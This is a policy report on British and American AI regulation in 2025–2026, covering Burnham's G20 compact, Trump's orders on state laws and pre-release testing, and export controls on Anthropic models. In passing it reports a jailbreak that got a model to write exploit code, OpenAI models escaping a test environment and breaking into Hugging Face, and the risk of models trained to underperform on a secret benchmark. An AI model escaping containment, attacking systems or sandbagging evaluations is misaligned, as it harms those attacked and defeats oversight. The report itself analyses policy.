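When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had no timetable for an AI bill. Burnham pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, which would let ministers add requirements later, but he admitted that it doesn't fully deal with AI. It would require essential services and data centres to report serious cyberattacks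 within 24 hours. It mainly protects the targets of attacks and does not regulate the companies that build AI models.

### Who has agreed to it

As of 5 December 2026 the compact has no published text, and no other government has publicly accepted it. The committee, the money and the offer of help are the only parts that exist, and all three are within Burnham's own control. The G20 normally works by consensus, so any member can weaken a text or block it.

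The biggest obstacle is the United States. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". When Burnham used the word "guardrails", he called it "President Trump's phrase", perhaps out of tact. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of an analysis by Politico, few people know what form the compact will take, and Britain will probably start private talks in Miami instead of making a public push. One senior figure suggested something like a "coalition of the willing", in which the countries that agree would go ahead without the others. This would be easier to achieve, but a coalition without the United States and China would leave out the governments with the most influence over frontier developers.

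The companies were friendly but made no commitments. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. He told MPs that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, asked whether the labs would accept the four principles, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham described the companies' worries but did not say whether they would allow inspection. Amodei had already proposed independent evaluators and mandatory risk assessments for American law, so Anthropic at least would have trouble objecting to the idea.

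On 4 December representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Buckingham Palace, where the Ditchley Foundation, a charity, published ten principles for responsible AI. King Charles had convened the talks that produced them. One is that humans must always control the technology (Associated Press, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). Hassabis called them an "important initiative". The principles create no duties, and the companies had no reason to refuse them.

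British reactions to the four principles were mostly warm. Byrne said they were "really good to hear" and echoed his committee's report. People disagreed about the bill and about whether Burnham would stick to his plan. He had told MPs it was "unbelievable" how much the importance of AI had grown since July. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timeline could still change dramatically.

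### Agreement first or law first

There is a decent case for Burnham's order of events. Most advanced models come from companies that the business committee itself described as beyond Britain's jurisdiction, so a British law alone might delay products in Britain without changing how anyone trains them. A law aimed at American companies in 2027 might also annoy Trump when Britain needed his agreement. Legislators would also struggle to write detailed rules for controlling models when the government's own experts know of no reliable way to control one.

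These arguments work better for some powers than for others. A regulator that could pause training would achieve little if the training happened in Texas. But Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have staff and customers in Britain. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test models before their release in Britain, require developers to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. None of this requires a treaty or a solution to the problem of control. The EU already regulates foreign developers that sell there.

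Britain can also persuade other countries to accept independent checks more easily if it requires them itself. Politico compared Burnham's hopes with the efforts of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. But those governments already had financial regulators and banking laws. They could carry out what they agreed by using and extending their existing powers, whereas Britain has no such powers over frontier AI.

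The history of the promise also counts against waiting. In 2023 Sunak said the government needed evidence before it legislated. By 2025 ministers were saying that existing regulators could do most of the job, and in 2026 Burnham says the world should agree first. Each reason made some sense at the time. But the institute has now been testing models for three years, and its directors have told the prime minister that safety methods may not keep up, which is the sort of evidence Sunak said he was waiting for.

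The two approaches are compatible. The business committee wants a British bill in the next session and has also called for evidence on a global convention in 2027. If officials drafted the bill while diplomats negotiated, waiting for the Manchester summit would delay it by a few months at most. A bill is very unlikely to appear before 2028 if drafting starts only after the summit, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029.

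## Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws. He had wanted Congress to override those laws that year, but it would not. Burnham, by contrast, could probably get an AI bill through Parliament and has chosen to wait.

### What Congress had refused

Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their 2025 budget bill. By late June, the Senate's version made each state choose between enforcing its AI laws and taking its share of a $42 billion federal broadband programme. Republican senators Ted Cruz of Texas, who had introduced the idea, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some laws. That deal fell apart during the final voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI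 Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Blackburn then joined Democrats in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and research groups on both the right and the left, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The 99-1 vote overstates the opposition in the Senate, since Cruz himself voted for the amendment after his deal failed.

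Supporters tried again in the autumn, using the annual defence bill. Their proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. Trump signed his order nine days later.

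### The instructions and their deadlines

Trump could not cancel a state law by order, but he could have the government sue states, withhold money from them, and argue that existing federal law overrode theirs. The Federal Register published the order's full text as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This table compares the order's instructions with what officials had done.

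| Who had to act | Instruction | Due | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Unpublished in June |
| Commerce Secretary | Bar the listed states from part of their broadband money | 11 March | No notice by 30 September |
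| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July, not final by 29 November |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline until the list appears |
| White House advisers | Write a proposal for a federal law | None | Published on 20 March; no law by 29 November |

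Only the Justice Department met its deadline, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out in June. The FTC issued only a proposal, and it was 16 weeks late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) attributed the delays partly to the difficulty of quickly writing novel policies that would survive in court. Biden's agencies had a better record, at least by the White House's own count, but most of their tasks involved writing guidance or hiring people, whereas Trump was asking agencies to find powers that Congress had declined to give them.

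### The case against Colorado

Trump suggested two main legal grounds for suing states. The first is that state AI laws unconstitutionally interfere with trade between states. Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over that trade that a state may not discriminate against it or burden it excessively, even where Congress has done nothing. A company can't easily train one model for Colorado and another for Utah, so a Colorado rule may in practice govern what people in Utah get. But this argument is hard to win, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, although nearly all of those farmers were in other states. The second ground is that existing federal regulations already override the state law, but there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the task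 force may also use any other legal argument.

Setting up the task force did not change any company's legal duties, because only a court can block a state law. The order's wording lets the task force choose its own targets, and the Justice Department entered a case in April without any list from Commerce. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* had predicted that Commerce would have to refer a law to the task force before the task force could challenge it.

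The case concerned a 2024 Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state AI law Trump named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It applied to AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring, and required both developers and the businesses using their systems to disclose information and take steps to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit on 24 April, and did not tell Axios whether the task force was responsible for the request.

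The department argued that Colorado had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and did not rely on interstate trade or federal regulations. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups such as races or sexes, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Even if this argument is right, it would not work against a law about biological weapons or stolen model weights, because such a law has nothing to do with race or sex.

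No court ruled on it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court decided xAI's planned request for an injunction. Colorado's Democratic attorney general had joined xAI and the department in asking to suspend the case's deadlines. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. The new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

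Colorado's rewrite of its AI law is the nearest thing to a victory the order has produced, but it's doubtful how much the order contributed. Governor Polis had expressed reservations about the original law the day he signed it, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), and legislators had already postponed it once in 2025. xAI sued before the Justice Department got involved. The prospect of fighting the federal government as well may have made a rewrite more attractive, but the law's supporters were already losing the argument within the state.

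### The broadband money

Trump told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the money left over from the $42.45 billion broadband programme that Congress created in 2021. About $21 billion was left after the states had planned their networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). States hoped to spend it on uses such as job training, remote medical care and help for small rural businesses. For some states, the leftover money is most of what they were due. New Hampshire, for example, has nearly $200 million left over, compared with $18.6 million for building networks.

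Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly. An agency can add only the conditions that a statute allows, and the 2021 law does not mention AI regulation. A state that lost its money could also argue in court that the Senate had rejected almost the same condition, 99 to 1, a few months before Trump's order. The order applies the ban only to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and federal law may not allow much of it.

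Nobody has had to test this. Arielle Roth, who runs the agency in charge of the programme, had told Congress that guidance on the leftover money would come by the end of summer. On 3 September the agency allowed states to spend some of it on another round of construction and postponed the rest. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, then pressed for an answer. The delay affects states that have passed no AI laws as much as it affects California, so it works poorly as a punishment. Legislators also can't tell which bills would cost their state its money until Commerce publishes its list.

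Trump also told every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state with an offending law might have to agree not to enforce it while the grant lasted. By mid-June there was no sign that the administration had withheld money from any state over an AI law, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News.

### The trade and communications regulators

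The FTC's argument was the most inventive. FTC (2026) published it in July, and it has four steps:

1. Federal law forbids businesses to deceive customers.
2. A company that secretly bends its model's answers towards an ideology deceives customers who expect accurate answers.
3. A state law that makes a company bend its model's answers therefore makes it break federal law.
4. Where the two conflict, federal law wins.

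The third step is weak because a company could obey both laws by telling its customers how it adjusts the model. Deception depends on what customers don't know, and Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says the policy targets companies that distort outputs towards "undisclosed objectives". EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the commission has no power to override state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. A policy statement describes how the commission intends to use its powers, and judges can disagree with it.

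The commission's main example was Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had replaced seven weeks earlier. Sequeira (2026) pointed this out at the time in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

The FCC's task mattered more for frontier safety, because state laws on frontier models work largely by requiring developers to disclose information, and a federal disclosure standard could override them directly. But the FCC regulates telephones, broadcasting and similar services, and it is doubtful that Congress has given it any authority over AI models. The FCC also does not have to start until 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, and Commerce missed its deadline, which has delayed the FCC's step too.

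### The case for one national standard

In the order, Trump argued that state laws should be overridden because fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, particularly for start-ups, because some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and because some state laws in effect regulate people outside the state. The race with China was behind all three reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described varying state laws as creating an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

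The argument about start-ups works well against broad laws that cover every business using AI, but less well against frontier safety laws, which apply only to developers of the largest models. Those companies can afford lawyers, and the states have copied much of one another's wording. The states' rules could still diverge. A developer might soon need a yearly compliance audit for Illinois and an evaluation of its models every four months for Massachusetts.

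The administration's proposal for a national standard, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (20 March 2026), was a four-page outline that, according to Axios, read more like a list of priorities than a concrete plan. In it, the administration urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with its approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. On frontier models, it asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies could understand what the models can do, partly by consulting their developers. Because that duty would fall on agencies, developers would have fewer legal duties than they have now if Congress overrode the state safety laws and enacted only that passage.

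Trump told his advisers that their proposal to Congress should not override state laws on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on states' own use of AI. These exceptions did not apply to the task force, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

### What governors and state legislators said

A few weeks before Trump signed the order, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the idea of overriding state AI laws "a subsidy to Big Tech," according to StateScoop. Florida then went further than most Democratic states. In June 2026 it became the first state to bring a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing the company of knowingly releasing an unsafe product. In September its attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails,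 according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Florida acted in court rather than through a new AI statute, so a list of "onerous" AI laws might not have covered its actions.

Democratic governors talked mostly about the lack of federal rules. When Gavin Newsom of California issued an AI order in September 2026, his office said that Trump and Congress were "asleep at the wheel". JB Pritzker of Illinois answered Trump's remark about needing only a strong and smart president by saying that Trump was "neither of those things". Both men may run for president in 2028, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), so a public fight with Trump over AI probably helps them politically. Newsom also had more to defend than any other governor, because California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to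 The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

Four days after the signing, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, objected on constitutional grounds that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state regulation of AI. The order's drafters seem to have known this, since they left it to Congress to override state laws.

### The frontier safety laws

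No state is known to have repealed its frontier safety law because of the order, and several have added to theirs.

- **California** passed its Transparency in Frontier AI Act in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump's order. It made safety frameworks of the kind promised at Seoul compulsory for large developers.
- **New York** has a law with safety and transparency requirements for the most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it later in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's.
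- **Illinois** legislators passed a bill in 2026 that requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and to get an independent auditor to report every year on whether they are following them. It passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.
- **Massachusetts** has a Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backs it, and OpenAI has backed a narrower version.

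The Illinois audit improves on anything the companies had promised the White House in 2023, because an auditor can look inside a company. But the auditor compares a company with its own framework. If the framework includes a promise to test before release whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether the tests took place. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company set its danger threshold sensibly, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The Massachusetts bill would address this through direct tests of the model, which are harder and more expensive.

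An audit also depends on who carries it out, since a developer could hire a friendly consultant. In September 2026 Newsom signed two California laws on independent verification organisations, which would do this kind of checking. Anthropic endorsed both laws, as did OpenAI after changing its position. On 18 September Newsom issued his order, which speeds up the work and also deals with "kill switches" for AI. It shows what an executive order can do when a new statute supports it, because the legislature had already agreed to the policy and Newsom only had to make his own agencies move faster.

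Trump's order could still threaten these laws through the Commerce list. Trump wanted the list to cover any law that forces developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and frontier safety laws consist largely of disclosure requirements. Courts usually let governments require factual statements from businesses, so a company might do better by arguing that its framework contains opinions about risk that the state has no right to demand. The department has not made that argument against any frontier safety law in the cases described here.

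### Whether the order deterred anyone

States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy non-profit. Totals vary with what people count. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted more than 600 bills in 47 states, up 24% in a year, while Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports more than 1,800 in 46 legislatures by July. Neither count shows any sign that the order deterred legislators from introducing AI bills.

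But the number of bills is a weak measure, because most bills die and nobody can count the ones that legislators decided not to introduce. The content of the bills is more informative. Legislators have largely given up on broad laws that would hold developers responsible for bias, and now write narrower ones on chatbots, children, hiring or catastrophic risk. The administration can claim that states have retreated, but the retreat began before the order. Governors had vetoed or stalled the broad bills because they thought them too hard on the industry. In December 2024, Texas legislators drafted a bill similar to Colorado's law, but they ended up with a much narrower act, which was already law when Trump signed his order.

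The better evidence that the order had an effect comes from Republican states. By April 2026 White House officials were intervening there to change AI bills they disliked, which Axios called an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach". This kind of pressure doesn't depend on a legal argument, and it works best on politicians who want the president's support. In Illinois, Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the audit bill, told a reporter who asked about Trump's threat, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

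If this is right, the order probably discouraged laws most in the states least likely to pass strict ones, and very little in the states where the main developers are based. The November 2026 elections have reduced its reach further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Democrats will also control both chambers of Congress from January, and the leading House bill on frontier AI is being rewritten to override only state laws weaker than itself.

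## The June 2026 order on testing models before release

Six months after trying to stop the states from regulating AI, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company had to take both offline.

### Why the administration changed course

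In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but limited access to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks, because the model could find and exploit flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and governments run on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, then called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

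The administration had treated most warnings about AI as a pretext for regulation. The warning about Mythos was harder to dismiss because the danger was specific and the likely victims included federal agencies and large banks. Even David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser who opposed new rules, accepted that the concerns were legitimate. Some of Trump's supporters wanted to go much further than the White House. In May, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to make testing mandatory (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

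### The signing that Trump called off

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

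Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Sacks's role is the best documented. He called Trump that morning without telling White House staff, who had believed he supported the order, according to a Politico report cited in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called. Musk said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. But according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The industry was divided, with OpenAI supporting the order, according to Semafor.

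Sacks feared that a voluntary review would one day become mandatory. He had also said on his podcast that pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. Such restraint works only while every company with such a model makes the same choice. Within weeks, Anthropic itself began selling a model of this class to the public, with stronger safeguards.

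The leaked draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. The Next Web described this testing as mandatory, but it was voluntary in the draft too, and the draft already contained the clause ruling out a licensing scheme. The biggest change was a shorter review. Companies had pushed for 14 days, Pigman reports, and Trump eventually signed an order with a limit of 30.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who supported the draft, admitted that the 90-day window had a real drawback, because a company that took part would release its model later than one that didn't. They also doubted whether CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that companies recently released six models in three months. If the government reviewed every one, it would be testing about six models at any time with a 90-day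 window, and about two with a 30-day window. The shorter window makes the queue manageable but gives testers a third of the time with each model.

### What the order set up

Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals at length with the government's own computer systems. The part on testing models works like this:

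1. Within 60 days, agencies create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's ability to carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials but makes the decision.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
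4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can fix their own systems.

In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", though most news reports said they came before its public release. A company that releases a model to those partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, might therefore hand it to the government months before the public sees it.

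The benchmark concerns only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although Biden's 2023 order required developers to report tests for both dangers.

Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearing house for software flaws, working with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Models like Mythos can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may find the same flaw. The clearing house coordinates the search for flaws, confirms which ones are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure join voluntarily. Giving the lead to the Treasury surprised people in the industry, because CISA normally does this kind of work. Frazier and Rozenshtein suspect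 the choice reflected Bessent's large role in AI policy since Mythos.

The last clause of the testing section provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what agencies can do under that section. Another clause preserves all the powers they already have under other laws, including export control law.

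Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order as an important step. The White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute was fairly positive but worried about how much discretion the NSA director had. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

### Eighteen days of export controls

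On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos, which has fewer, went to a few partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had all helped look for ways around Fable's safeguards before the launch.

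At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

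Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence for something that doesn't require one under the general rules. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese buyers. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) found that the method was not new but called the breadth of this order unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never applied export controls to AI models or to providing access to them.

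Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specifics. Officials had told the company only orally that someone had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

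Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. They had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on that exploit, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight that produced the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and China's Moonshot. These tests are not neutral evidence, since Anthropic was defending its product, but it did name the models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The administration replied that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

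Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the letter before a House committee in July. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he answered (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the department had evaluated the risk itself and that CAISI was the office that made such assessments. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the launch and repaired versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on models, so outsiders will find it hard to reconcile the two accounts.

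Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision. They review applications for export licences, but he said that an is-informed letter does not need their approval. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked whether the decision was lawful. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the procedure Congress set for controlling emerging technologies, which includes public notice. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before the is-informed letter went out.

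On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations and to its own foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

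In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's letter. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards.

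OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, at the administration's urging, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable. No export-control letter to OpenAI is publicly known.

### The framework of 4 August

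A White House official told Semafor that agencies had finished the details of the voluntary review by the 1 August deadline. Trump had told the agencies to design it "with AI developers", and Anthropic had been talking to officials for months. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details shortly before meeting officials at the White House on 4 August.

Those four companies attended, as did Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms, according to press reports. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) described the meetings as staff-level. The attending companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the text, so outsiders know about it from people who were briefed.

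By their accounts, the framework covers models that are closed (the developer does not publish the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies can hand over a model for up to 30 days and should send a version as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials from several agencies run the review, keep the model in a high-security environment and log access to it. The developer's own employees face limits on using the model during the review.

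The limit on employees is a surprisingly strong measure, because most proposals to regulate AI ignore what companies do with their models before release. The preference for launch-ready versions weakens it. In July, two OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A review that begins shortly before launch would probably have come too late to prevent this.

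Officials have given no public reason for leaving out open-weight models. The June order makes no such distinction, so the exemption appeared when agencies wrote the details. One likely reason is that the scheme depends on giving a model to trusted partners first, while a developer that publishes its weights usually gives them to everybody at once. Lobbying is another possible reason. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open-weight models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent the week before the meeting. The timing doesn't prove that he asked for the exemption or got it.

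The exemption for open models may not last, as officials said on 4 August that they were considering adding them to the framework (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). For now the framework excludes the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry Washington most, though a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA anyway. American developers of open models are not sure the exemption helps them, because customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

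### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

The text makes the arrangement voluntary, and there is no publicly known case of the government punishing a developer for refusing a review. Lutnick acted against Anthropic after a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a model already on sale, not because the company had refused a review. Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable before its launch.

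But companies know that the government has another way to restrict a model, on much harsher terms.

| | Review under the June order | Export-control letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA director decides which models are covered | The Commerce Secretary, without a formal review by other departments |
| On what basis | A classified test of cyber abilities | The department's own assessment, which it did not make public |
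| When | Before release to partners | Three days after release |
| If the company refuses | No penalty under the order | Criminal and civil penalties |
| When it ends | After 30 days at most | When the Commerce Secretary decides |

Kessler connected the two at a public hearing. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked him what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June order.

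OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 is further evidence that leading American developers are not really free to ignore the framework, even though the order is voluntary. A small developer whose models are far from the frontier probably can ignore it.

The threat has limits. A company that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans, although it would lose its foreign customers and staff. The controls on Anthropic ended within three weeks, probably too soon for a court to test whether the law allows them to work this way.

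Critics on the left and right have concluded that the framework amounts to licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, described a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Real licensing would be better for companies in some ways, because a statute would normally require published criteria and allow appeals.

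On the day it received the letter, Anthropic similarly argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releases, but told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. Lutnick's letter fits their warning, because it came after Trump signed the order but before the process existed. It also suggests that the order was not enough by itself, since Commerce kept the power to act alone after the framework was finished.

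### The argument about secrecy

On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories, who disagree about most other things, included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress from the left, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute from the free-market right.

They wanted the standards, the requirements and an explanation of how the process works, though they accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security or confidentiality. They argued that the government was getting early access to extremely powerful technology and the power to deny or restrict everyone else's access, and that the public had no way to check how it used that power. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write rules on frontier AI without seeing the administration's own.

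Mitchell reports that the administration's defenders gave two reasons for secrecy, national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape the review, but it is a weak reason to hide the rest. Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The second reason is weaker still, because agencies regularly publish rules that they later revise.

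Some critics think secrecy favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the big developers had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Companies that were not briefed have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. The immediate harm is probably small, because few of them have a model near the threshold, but it would grow if banks or government buyers began to treat a federal review as a mark of quality.

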